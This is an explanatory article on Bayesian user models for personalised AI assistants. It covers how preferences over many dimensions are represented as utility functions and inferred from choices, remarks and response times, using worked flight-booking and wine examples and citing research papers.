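# Bayesian user models for personalised AI assistants: representing and eliciting human preferences with many dimensions

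## What a Bayesian user model is

A Bayesian user model is a program's estimate of what one person wants. The program spreads probability over the many things the person might want, and revises those probabilities whenever the person makes a choice, says something or answers a question. Personalised AI assistants need this kind of estimate because people seldom explain the preferences behind their requests.

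In an example from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a traveller tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The assistant now knows which flight to book today, but it has learned very little about what to book next month, when the route, fares and airlines will be different. The JetBlue flight was expensive, so perhaps the traveller doesn't mind paying more. Perhaps they like JetBlue enough to accept a high fare, but would still take the cheaper of two JetBlue flights. Or perhaps they chose the flight because it was the quickest. The booking is consistent with all three explanations, so an assistant that books the next trip unprompted has to act without knowing which is true.

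### Preferences as numbers, beliefs as probabilities

A preference is a tendency to choose one option over another. A preference dimension is a way options differ that a user may care about, such as fare, airline or number of stops. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the user prefers. In the simplest kind, the number is a weighted sum. Each dimension has a weight for how much it counts for this user and in which direction, and θ (theta) stands for the whole list of weights. Lin and colleagues describe every flight by eight numbers and give every traveller eight weights, each of them −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so even this small scheme allows 5⁸, or 390,625, different travellers.

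The assistant cannot observe θ. What it can have is a probability for each possible θ. The prior is the set of probabilities before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the set afterwards. The likelihood connects them: it is the probability that a user with a given θ would have made the observed choice or remark. Bayes' rule for preferences is then

$$P(\theta \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

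The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For each θ, the program multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one. The posterior from one choice becomes the prior for the next.

An invented example with only three kinds of traveller shows the arithmetic. The traveller has just chosen an expensive nonstop JetBlue flight over a cheap flight with a stop.

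| What the traveller mostly wants | Prior | Likelihood of this choice | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low fare | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A short journey | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| JetBlue | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

This one choice almost rules out the bargain hunter. The odds between the other two users remain 3 to 2 because both were equally likely to make it, and a choice changes the odds between two users only when one was more likely to make it than the other.

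To turn the posterior into a recommendation, the assistant works out how good each option *d* would be for each possible user, averages those utilities using the posterior as weights, and picks the option with the highest average:

$$d^{*} = \arg\max_{d} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{evidence})\; u(d;\theta)$$

This is the expected-utility rule. Suppose next month's options are a nonstop Delta flight and a JetBlue flight with one short stop. The Delta flight has utility 1 for the traveller who wants a short journey and 0.1 for both the JetBlue loyalist and the bargain hunter. The JetBlue flight has utility 0.7 for the short-journey traveller, 1 for the loyalist and 0.4 for the bargain hunter. The expected utilities are about 0.59 for Delta and 0.78 for JetBlue, so the assistant should propose JetBlue, even though the most probable traveller prefers Delta.

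### The parts of the machine

Take away the flights and every such system still needs five things: a space of possible preferences, a prior over that space, a likelihood, a way to get evidence, and a decision rule. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets them out in general form. The space contains every utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The prior is a probability density over those functions. The likelihood is a "response model", which allows a user to answer yes when the true answer is no. Evidence comes from questions, each with a cost for the trouble of answering it, and the system finally takes the decision with the highest expected utility. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's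 utility function.)

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) applies the same structure to language-model assistants helping a new user. The hidden state is the user's preference profile. The assistant can ask about one criterion at a time, up to a fixed number of questions. Its final decision is a written response, whereas Boutilier's system would pick from a list.

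Each part carries an assumption that the evidence may never correct. A θ with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the traveller does. The averaging step assumes that the utilities of different possible users are on a common scale, which no ranking of flights can reveal. If all of the short-journey traveller's utilities are multiplied by ten, that traveller still ranks every flight as before, but the Delta flight now has the highest average utility, so the recommendation changes. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that taking this expectation is "not unproblematic" and suggests that an uneasy reader think of utility as money or some other surrogate. In a separate paper on this "expected expected utility", he warns again that the resulting decisions can be sensitive to the scale. Most later systems simply fix one.

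### Why keep a distribution

A program could keep only the average utility of each outcome, discard the rest of the distribution, and still make today's booking correctly. As Boutilier points out, expected utility is linear in the utilities, so the immediate decision depends only on those averages. The Delta example is therefore a weaker argument than it seems against storing one best guess about the user, which would be simpler.

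A program that kept only the averages would do worse later, because they don't contain what it needs to update properly on the next choice or to judge whether to ask a question first. The distribution puts 0.54 on a short journey and 0.36 on JetBlue, so a question that separates these two could change the booking, while a question about fares probably could not. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that uses the distribution to decide whether to ask. It computes the best strategy under the current distribution, then estimates the expected loss, which is how much worse that strategy is than the best one for the person's true utilities, averaged over the utilities they might have. If the loss is below a threshold, the program stops asking and recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question,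 updates the distribution and repeats the process. A program that held only a single best guess would calculate an expected loss of zero, so it would never ask anything.

A distribution is also practical because nobody can determine θ completely. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first appeared in 2000) considers decisions about prenatal testing, where an outcome combines factors such as the type of test, the health of the fetus and a possible miscarriage. There are 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten an hour, so even the shorter list would take more than six hours per patient, and practitioners reported that inconsistent answers rise sharply after the first few questions as people tire. With a distribution, the interview can end early because partial knowledge is still usable and the remaining uncertainty is represented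 explicitly.

A good recommendation is weak evidence of a good user model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) separates three levels in an assistant: the action it recommends, the probability that it would choose each option, and its underlying beliefs about the user. Two assistants with different beliefs can recommend the same flight today and different flights when the options change. A fixed assumption can also produce good recommendations for a while. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report that language models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, which works only for users who do.

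### Watching and asking

An assistant can gather evidence about a user by observing what they do anyway or by asking them questions. Choices and answers both enter Bayes' rule through a likelihood. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for robots that a person can physically correct while talking to them, multiplies a prior by one likelihood for the correction and another for the words. *GUIDE* (2026) updates a single posterior using choices, answers to structured questions and free-text remarks.

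Watching requires no effort from the user, but the assistant can learn only from the situations that come along. If JetBlue always happens to run the fastest flight on the traveller's usual route, years of bookings will leave the odds at 3 to 2. Asking lets the assistant choose its evidence, and one question would settle the matter. But asking takes the user's time and assumes that the user knows the answer.

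Watching has a second weakness, which is that an assistant's suggestions can change the behaviour it learns from. *The Lumière Project*, a 1998 paper (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), describes a study at Microsoft in which human experts played the part of an automatic help system. The experts sat in another room, saw only the screen of a person working in Excel, and typed advice. They could work out what users were trying to do, but with difficulty, and they were usually unsure. When the advice was bad, users still took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. To the experts this looked like confirmation that they had guessed the goal, so they gave more of the same advice. Any assistant that learns from reactions to its own suggestions runs the same risk. If its likelihood ignores the suggestion, it will count the reaction as new evidence of what the user wants.

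The case for asking is even stronger in medicine. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that earlier choices, records and digital traces reflect past contexts and may miss later changes in a patient's values. It holds that inferred preferences can suggest what to ask a patient but must not replace the patient's current account when the patient can give one.

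### Where the idea comes from

Bayesian user models take the utility function and the interview from decision analysis, the craft of advising people on hard choices. In the classic interview question, the standard gamble, an analyst asks whether a person would prefer a middling outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of the middling outcome is the *p* at which the person has no preference between the two. Analysts traditionally treated the resulting utility function as known. Chajewska and Koller proposed treating it as a random variable and learning its distribution from a database of earlier patients, whose utilities fell into several clusters. Economists who study discrete choice, such as which of several products a person buys, reached similar mathematics starting from people's behaviour. Their random-utility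 model adds a random disturbance to a person's utility for each option and assumes the person picks the option with the highest result. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies this approach to language models.

Recommender systems match new items to what a user liked before, borrow from the tastes of similar users, or reason from stated requirements. In *Modeling needs user modeling*, Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) argue that most of these systems treat the user as a passive source of data who only reacts to suggestions, when real users have goals and plan towards them. (They also use "user model" more narrowly, to mean only the likelihood.) The Lumière project, which began in 1993, was an early attempt to infer a user's current goals. It computed probabilities over them from pauses, menu searches, undone commands and typed queries. A derivative of it shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant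 in Microsoft Office 97.

The last strand is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that this is a preference elicitation problem. They put one prior on reward functions and another on how reliably the observed agent pursues its reward, and derived the posterior. They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems and mazes, using simulated agents that made mistakes. The plans they computed from the inferred rewards served the agent better than its own behaviour had, while the three earlier methods they compared did not, on average, improve on the agent. This matters for assistants because a user model that only copies a person's habits will also copy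 their mistakes. However, the agents were simulated, and their mistakes followed the pattern that the model assumed. The method also learns only by observing the agent, without asking questions. A companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), extended the priors to several people at once, so that what the program learns about one person informs its guesses about another without treating them as the same person.

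### Why the average user is the wrong target

Developers usually align language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on it. This gives everybody the same reward model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The model learns to be direct, which suits the 40% badly. With three independent splits like this, only about 22% of people (0.6³) would be in the majority on all three, and the other 78% would get at least one trait they didn't prefer.

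Chajewska and colleagues describe how clinicians often used one "universal" utility function for all patients because eliciting utilities was laborious. This led to a recommendation of prenatal testing for every woman over 35, although in the paper's analysis the right choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

*The Sign Estimator* finds that when users differ systematically, standard reward learning on pooled data does not even recover the population's true mean utility. This can happen, for example, because a comparison records which answer a user preferred but little about how strongly, so a large group with a clear preference can outweigh a smaller group that cares far more.

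Personalisation can help users with minority preferences and still serve them less well than everyone else. Gârbacea expects it to help them without making the majority worse off, though she acknowledges risks such as filter bubbles and manipulation and would keep universal safety limits. But *PAFO* (2026) found that personalised reward models were substantially less accurate for users with minority preferences, who supply few examples to learn from.

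A Bayesian user model has a version of this problem whenever its prior comes from a population. In the table, the JetBlue loyalist started at 0.20 because such travellers are uncommon, and was still less likely than the short-journey traveller after the user made a typical loyalist's choice. Further choices can outweigh the prior. If the user next picks a slower JetBlue flight over a faster rival, which a loyalist would do nine times in ten and a short-journey traveller one time in ten, the odds go from 3 to 2 against the loyalist to 6 to 1 in favour.

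## Writing preferences over many dimensions as a utility function

Most user models use the weighted sum from the flight example. Written out for an option *o*, it is

$$U(o)=\sum_{k}\theta_k\,\phi_k(o)$$

where φ_k(o) (phi) is a feature, meaning a number that measures the option on dimension *k*, such as its fare or its number of stops, and θ_k is the user's weight on it. This is additive utility. Each dimension makes its own contribution to the total, and that contribution doesn't depend on the values of the other dimensions.

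Work on language models uses the same form. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) scores each answer on attributes such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and describes a user by the weights they give these attributes. The weights sum to one, so with three attributes the program has only two numbers to learn. But the weights cannot be negative, so the scheme cannot represent someone who dislikes humour.

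Weighted sums also make inference easy. If a user picks *a* over *b* and hasn't made a mistake, then Σ θ_k(φ_k(a) − φ_k(b)) must be greater than zero. The weights that satisfy this all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) narrows down the weights in this way. It defends the linear form with an argument from Ng and Russell (2000) that the features can absorb any non-linearity. For example, a traveller may like to leave at about ten in the morning. A weight on departure time can't represent this preference, because it can only favour earlier flights or later ones. A feature that measures the distance from ten o'clock works, but a traveller who prefers noon needs a different feature.

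### When a weighted sum is valid

Keeney and Raiffa set out the standard conditions in 1976. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) restates the weaker one, preferential independence, as the condition that a user's ranking of the values on some dimensions stays the same whatever values the other dimensions take. For example, a user meets this condition for stops if they prefer a nonstop flight to one with a stop, whatever the fare and airline.

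Additive utility requires more than preferential independence. According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), the user must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the values on each single dimension the same probabilities. Suppose a traveller always prefers a low fare and a nonstop flight. One lottery offers equal chances of a cheap nonstop flight and an expensive flight with a stop. The other offers equal chances of a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive nonstop flight. Both give a 50% chance of a low fare and a 50% chance of no stop, so a traveller with additive utility would be indifferent between them. A traveller who mainly wants to avoid an expensive flight with a stop would choose the second lottery. This traveller's utility is not additive, even though preferential independence holds.

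A weighted sum could still rank this traveller's options correctly when each flight's fare and stops are known. The error appears when outcomes are uncertain, as with a standby ticket. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) covers an intermediate condition, mutual utility independence, under which the user's attitude to gambles on any group of dimensions doesn't depend on the values at which the others are fixed. Utility is then either a sum or a product with one extra constant, and the product form would suit this traveller.

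A diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish fails even the weaker condition. Let φ_red be 1 for red wine and 0 for white. Two dinners that differ only in the wine differ only in φ_red, so choosing red with meat requires θ_red > 0, and choosing white with fish requires θ_red < 0. No weight satisfies both inequalities. If the diner eats meat and fish equally often, an additive user model will learn a weight near zero and predict that the diner doesn't care about wine, although their choices follow a strict rule.

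### Letting dimensions interact

The direct fix is to add an interaction term, a product of two features that has its own weight. If we code red wine as 1 and white as −1, and meat as 1 and fish as −1, the product is 1 for the two pairings the diner likes and −1 for the two they dislike. One positive weight on the product therefore describes the diner's preferences over these pairings completely.

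The trouble is that a designer who doesn't know which dimensions interact has to allow for every pair. Eight dimensions have 28 pairs. With the five possible values per weight from the flight example, the number of possible users grows as follows. (The counts leave out the user whose weights are all zero and who therefore cares about nothing.)

| Form of the user model | Weights | Possible users | Minimum yes/no answers to identify any one user |
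|---|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions | 4 | 5⁴ − 1 = 624 | 10 |
| Eight dimensions | 8 | 5⁸ − 1 = 390,624 | 19 |
| Eight dimensions and 28 interactions | 36 | 5³⁶ − 1 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 84 |

The last column follows from the fact that each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) points out. With *n* answers, an assistant can therefore distinguish at most 2ⁿ users, and fewer in practice because real answers contain mistakes.

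The number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but few people will sit through 84 comparisons. The number of possible users grows exponentially. A program can easily store a probability for each of 390,624 possible users, but going once through 1.5 × 10²⁵ of them at a billion updates a second would take about 460 million years, so the program would have to approximate.

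Generalised additive utility reduces the cost by letting dimensions interact only within chosen groups, which may overlap. For a dinner, it might be

$$U = u_1(\text{wine},\text{main course}) + u_2(\text{main course},\text{price})$$

Ten dimensions with three values each make 59,049 options. A table with a separate utility for every option needs 59,049 numbers, while an additive utility needs 30. A generalised additive utility that pairs each dimension with the next one needs 81. For this form to be valid, the user must be indifferent between lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of values within each group, which is the lottery condition applied to groups of dimensions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that generalised additive utilities range from plain additive utility to a table with no structure, and that most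 realistic problems arguably fall in between.

Overlapping groups are harder to ask about, as an example adapted from Braziunas and Boutilier shows. Suppose u₁ gives 10 to red wine with meat and 5 to red wine with fish. Now subtract 5 from every meat entry in u₁ and add it to the meat entries in u₂, and do the opposite for fish. The two scores in u₁ swap to 5 and 10, yet every complete dinner has the same total as before. A score for a pairing therefore means nothing by itself, so an assistant cannot just ask the diner for it. Braziunas and Boutilier instead ask about a few dimensions at a time, while holding the other dimensions that share a group with them at agreed default values. The user also answers some questions about complete options, which put the groups on a common scale. On a configuration problem with 26 variables, their program chose its questions quickly enough for interactive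 use.

### Rules and priorities

People rarely describe their preferences in numbers. A diner might say, "I prefer meat to fish. With meat I want red wine, and with fish I want white." A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records such statements as a graph. An arrow runs from the main course to the wine, and a table gives the preferred wine for each main course. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the wine rule as its standard example.

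Each preference statement holds with all else equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant tables of similar height, wood and price, and he didn't say how much more he would pay for a round one. In a weighted sum, a remark like this determines the sign of a weight but not its size.

The diner's statements happen to rank all four meals. The diner prefers meat with red wine to meat with white, meat with white to fish with white (because the two differ only in the main course), and fish with white to fish with red. But if a traveller prefers low fares and nonstop flights, and neither preference depends on the other, a CP-net cannot rank a cheap flight with a stop against an expensive nonstop. A booking assistant faces this kind of decision every day, and without utilities it can't resolve it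 by averaging over possible users.

Some queries on CP-nets are also much harder to compute than others. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), finding the best option overall in a net without cycles takes time proportional to the net's size, but deciding whether the net ranks one given option above another is NP-hard even for such nets. No known method for that comparison is fast in every case.

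How hard a net is to learn depends on how many other dimensions can influence each preference. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, measure this difficulty by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of comparisons for which nets of a given kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. For *n* yes/no dimensions and no limit on influences, the VC dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, or 255 for eight dimensions. By a classical bound, identifying a net exactly then takes at least 106 questions in the worst case. If at most one other dimension influences each preference, their lower bound on the VC dimension is only 15, and they give a near-optimal questioning procedure for this case. These figures assume comparisons between options that differ in a single dimension. An assistant can ask for such comparisons but will seldom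 observe them, because two real flights usually differ in several ways.

Some people apply their dimensions in strict order, which is called a lexicographic preference, after the way a dictionary orders words. A traveller might compare stops first and look at fares only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce this if each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones, such as 128, 64, 32, ..., 1 for eight yes/no dimensions. The five-value scale for flights can't, because two dimensions weighted 0.5 can cancel one weighted 1.

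The order in which attributes matter can also depend on the values of earlier attributes. In the car example in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019), the buyer considers body type first and likes minivans best. Among minivans, price matters next, and the buyer prefers a medium price to a low one. A tree with a different order on each branch represents this. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) gives an upper bound on the number of examples sufficient to learn such trees. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of attributes but with the square of the number of leaves, so adding branches for exceptions raises it much more than adding attributes does.

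Rules like these are common enough to matter. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a qualitative study of how people would prioritise patients for kidney transplants, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

### Leaving the shape open

A Gaussian process avoids choosing among these shapes in advance. It is a probability distribution over whole utility functions, under which the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, recommend it because it goes beyond linear utility and also estimates its own uncertainty. The designer's assumptions go into the kernel, a function that says how strongly the utilities of two options should resemble each other. A common choice is

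$$k(x,x')=\exp(-\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$$

where *x* and *x′* are the feature lists of the two options and λ (lambda) sets how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. When a user prefers one option, the estimated utility of similar options rises too, and distant options hardly change. The diner poses no difficulty here, since red wine with meat and red wine with fish are different points and can have different utilities.

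Bıyık and colleagues tested the idea with a robot arm that played a version of mini-golf with several targets. People taught it which targets they preferred by comparing pairs of shots, which differed only in speed and angle. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that a linear utility can encode only whether to shoot left or right and hard or soft, so a target near the middle can never have the highest utility. Each model learned from 15 comparisons and was then used to predict people's answers to new ones. The researchers report that the Gaussian process significantly widened the range of preferences the robot could represent and still needed little data.

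That task had two features, and Bıyık and colleagues say they assume a small number for computational reasons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) warns that computing time and memory scale poorly with the number of both dimensions and observations. The user's effort also rises with more dimensions, because the kernel uses each answer as evidence only about nearby options, and most options are then far from anything the user has seen. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that one comparison reveals little about the function and that more dimensions make this worse, so its method shows users several images at once and lets them pick more than one.

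### How priors make learning possible again

The figure of 1.5 × 10²⁵ possible users treats them all as equally likely, which is unrealistic. Most people care about a few things, and these preferences tend to be correlated. A prior that includes this knowledge can make a large space manageable.

Sparsity means that most of a person's weights are zero. If the model keeps all 36 weights from the table but at most three of them differ from zero for any one user, the number of possible users falls to 467,184, about as many as for eight dimensions with no interactions. The program still has to learn which three weights matter, but 19 yes/no answers could in principle be enough.

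In *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised answers from language-model assistants, a user's profile lists the attributes that matter for a task, the value the user prefers on each and a weight for its importance. Two patients may both care about empathy and technical jargon but weight them differently, and the same person's preferred values can change from one task to another. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* uses tasks from this benchmark with 20 to 30 criteria each. A simulated user cares about only two to four of these on average, so a question picked at random will usually be about something that doesn't matter to the user.

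When dimensions are correlated, a question about one also informs the assistant's estimates of the others. Suppose that two weights are jointly normal across the population, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. If an assistant learns that a user's first weight is exactly 1, its best estimate of the second moves from 0 to 0.8, and the variance around that estimate falls from 1 to 0.36.

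*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* learns correlations like these from complete profiles of other users. In tests without the correlations, the system scored about as well as a program that asks nothing and gives everyone the population average, no matter how many questions the system asked. With the correlations, after five questions, it reached 77% to 87% of the score that an assistant with the user's true profile would get. The population average alone reached 72% to 82%, so the questions added four to six points on each set of tasks, and most of the score came from knowledge of the population. The users were simulated and answered consistently from fixed profiles. For a real person with an unusual combination of tastes, such as formal definitions and jokes, the system would start from a worse guess and need more answers to correct it.

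### Profiles in words, and what ambiguity means

A profile can also be a description in ordinary language. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses film profiles with entries such as a taste for silly humour, three favourite directors and a limited interest in animated musical dramas. The profile can mention silly humour without anyone first defining a feature for it. A program fills in a new user's profile by asking questions, from general to specific, and adding each question and answer to the text.

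This flexibility has two drawbacks. The program stores each answer without a likelihood, so a hasty answer counts as much as a considered one. And because there is no utility function, a language model must reinterpret the profile's text for every decision.

Those words are often ambiguous. In a Bayesian user model, a remark is ambiguous when its likelihood is about equally high for users who would want different options. A traveller who asks for "something comfortable" might mean a nonstop flight, more legroom or a departure that isn't too early in the morning. If three of the eight flight dimensions concern comfort, and the remark implies only that at least one of the three has a positive weight, then 306,250 of the 390,624 possible users fit it, and the assistant has ruled out 22% of them. If the traveller meant that all three weights are positive, only 25,000 users would remain, but the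 assistant doesn't know which meaning was intended.

Vague terms add a second unknown. "Comfortable" is not one of the features, and at best it is some mixture of them:

$$\text{comfort}(o)=\sum_k a_k\,\phi_k(o)$$

The numbers *a* specify what comfort consists of for this person, so the assistant needs a joint distribution over *a* and θ. Legroom contributes to utility through the product θ_c × a_legroom, where θ_c is the traveller's weight on comfort, and bookings reveal only that product. A long booking history can therefore show that legroom matters a lot to someone without showing whether it is part of what they mean by "comfortable". Comfort may also depend on a feature that nobody listed, or the traveller may not have decided yet what they mean by it.

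*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found this gap between words and features in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much seven attributes of AI answers mattered to them and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Chen and colleagues computed text measures meant to match the attributes. People who gave an attribute high priority favoured answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute, but not answers that scored higher on its text measure. So a word like "factual" seems to refer to an impression that readers partly share and that no single text measure captured.

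The stated priorities were not very informative. The average importance was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, and almost anyone would agree that both matter. Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. A request for shorter answers comes close to identifying both a feature and the sign of its weight.

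### An easy form or a faithful one

A utility function with a simple form can be badly wrong. Kitch and Shah consider people who rate things on several criteria and then give an overall score. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some such people, even the best additive model, which can use any curve for each criterion and every possible interaction, has an error within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. A designer can also misread a linear model and conclude that the less important of two criteria matters more.

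Those are worst cases. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, their more flexible method had up to 69% less of the error that a better model could remove than linear regression did, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. The method starts from a flexible function, penalises it for departing from a straight line, and sets the size of the penalty by testing on held-out data. When people's preferences really are linear, it does nearly as well as linear regression. It is an attractive compromise for data pooled from many raters, but it suits a single new user less well, because one person supplies few examples to hold out and the diner's taste in wine violates the method's one assumption.

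Evidence about any one person is very scarce. Chen and colleagues found that participants differed stably in how they weighted several features, especially length. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual weights well. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the whole population improved it by 1.11. If a dozen weights are hard to learn for each person, learning a separate set of 28 interaction terms is not feasible. It makes more sense to learn the complicated structure from many people and only a few numbers for each person.

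More data about a person reduces uncertainty about the weights, but it cannot fix a utility function whose form cannot represent that person's preferences. Suppose a diner chooses red wine with meat and white with fish. After a thousand dinners, half with meat and half with fish, an additive model would be very sure that the diner has no preference about wine. Preventing this doesn't require all 28 interactions. The one between wine and main dish is enough, and common knowledge about food identifies it. For pairs that nobody can name in advance, the designer can include an interaction with a prior concentrated near zero. The model then treats a new user's preferences as nearly additive at first, and the interaction weight moves away from zero only if that person's choices keep contradicting the additive model.

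## Treating choices and remarks as evidence

After choosing a utility function, the designer still has to specify a likelihood. Made-up likelihoods such as 0.10 and 0.90 were enough for the JetBlue booking, but a working system calculates them with a choice rule, which is an assumption about how reliably people pick the option they prefer.

### The strict rule and the softmax rule

Under the strict rule, the user always picks the option with the highest utility. A choice has probability 1 for every θ that ranks the chosen option first and probability 0 for every other θ, so each choice permanently rules out some possible users.

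Under the softmax rule, better options are more likely but not certain:

$$P(o\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta U(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\beta U(o')}}$$

The sum runs over all the options on offer, and β sets how reliable the user is. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the rule approaches the strict one. With only two options, *a* and *b*, it simplifies to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a\text{ over }b\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U(a)-U(b))}}$$

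Only the gap between the two utilities matters here, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. This 1952 model is also the standard one for training language models on human comparisons, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) note in *From Weights to Words*.

Suppose a traveller is choosing between two flights, with price and duration each scaled from 0 to 1. User A cares twice as much about price as about duration and has weights (−1, −0.5). User B has the reverse weights, (−0.5, −1).

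| | Price | Duration | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Option 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

The assistant starts with even odds on A and B, and β is 4. The traveller chooses option 2, the fast and expensive flight. For B this option is better by 0.3, so the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.77. For A it is worse by 0.3, and the probability is 0.23. The posterior for B is therefore 0.77. Under the strict rule, A would never choose option 2, so the posterior for B would be 1.

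Now the same two flights come up again and the traveller chooses option 1. Under softmax, the likelihoods swap, the two choices cancel out, and the posterior returns to 0.50. Under the strict rule, the first choice ruled out A and the second rules out B, so no possible user is left and the program would have to divide by zero to continue.

Whether 0.50 is a sensible answer depends on who else the traveller could be. Suppose there is also a user C, with weights (−0.75, −0.75), who is indifferent between these flights. If all three users start with a probability of one third, the two contradictory choices raise C's probability to 0.41 and lower A's and B's to 0.29 each.

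The value of β determines how fast the assistant learns:

| β | Probability of B after one choice of option 2 | Choices of option 2 in a row needed for B to pass 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 1 |

### What choices leave open

Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of flights unchanged, so under the strict rule θ and 2θ predict the same choices, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Softmax has a similar limit, because β and θ enter the formula only as a product. A traveller with β = 4 and weights (−0.5, −1) makes every choice with the same probabilities as one with β = 2 and weights (−1, −2). Choices alone therefore can't show whether a traveller is a careful chooser with mild preferences or a less careful one with strong preferences. Designers usually fix β, or the overall size of the weights, and learn the rest.

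This does no harm when the assistant only has to rank flights for a known user. It matters when the assistant has to weigh a gain in utility against something outside the list, such as the nuisance of interrupting the traveller to suggest a better flight, because the careless traveller would gain twice as much from the interruption.

Response times can help to tell these travellers apart. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a threshold amount. The evidence builds up faster when the gap in utility is larger, and a more careful person has a higher threshold. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that this model reduces to the logit model, which is softmax under another name, if the observer ignores the times. With the noise fixed at one unit, a threshold *a* and a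 drift *v* give

$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad \text{mean time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

A careful traveller with *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.3 and a hasty one with *a* = 1 and *v* = 0.6 both choose their preferred flight 77% of the time, but the careful traveller takes four times as long on average. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites Alós-Ferrer and colleagues as showing that choices and response times together identify preferences better than choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training reward models. An assistant would need to treat this evidence cautiously, since a slow reply may only mean that the user was interrupted.

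The JetBlue booking also didn't show which difference between the flights mattered, and this problem gets worse as the number of features grows. In an example from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a student picks Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and liberal arts focus, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model with thousands of features treats all such differences as equally plausible reasons.

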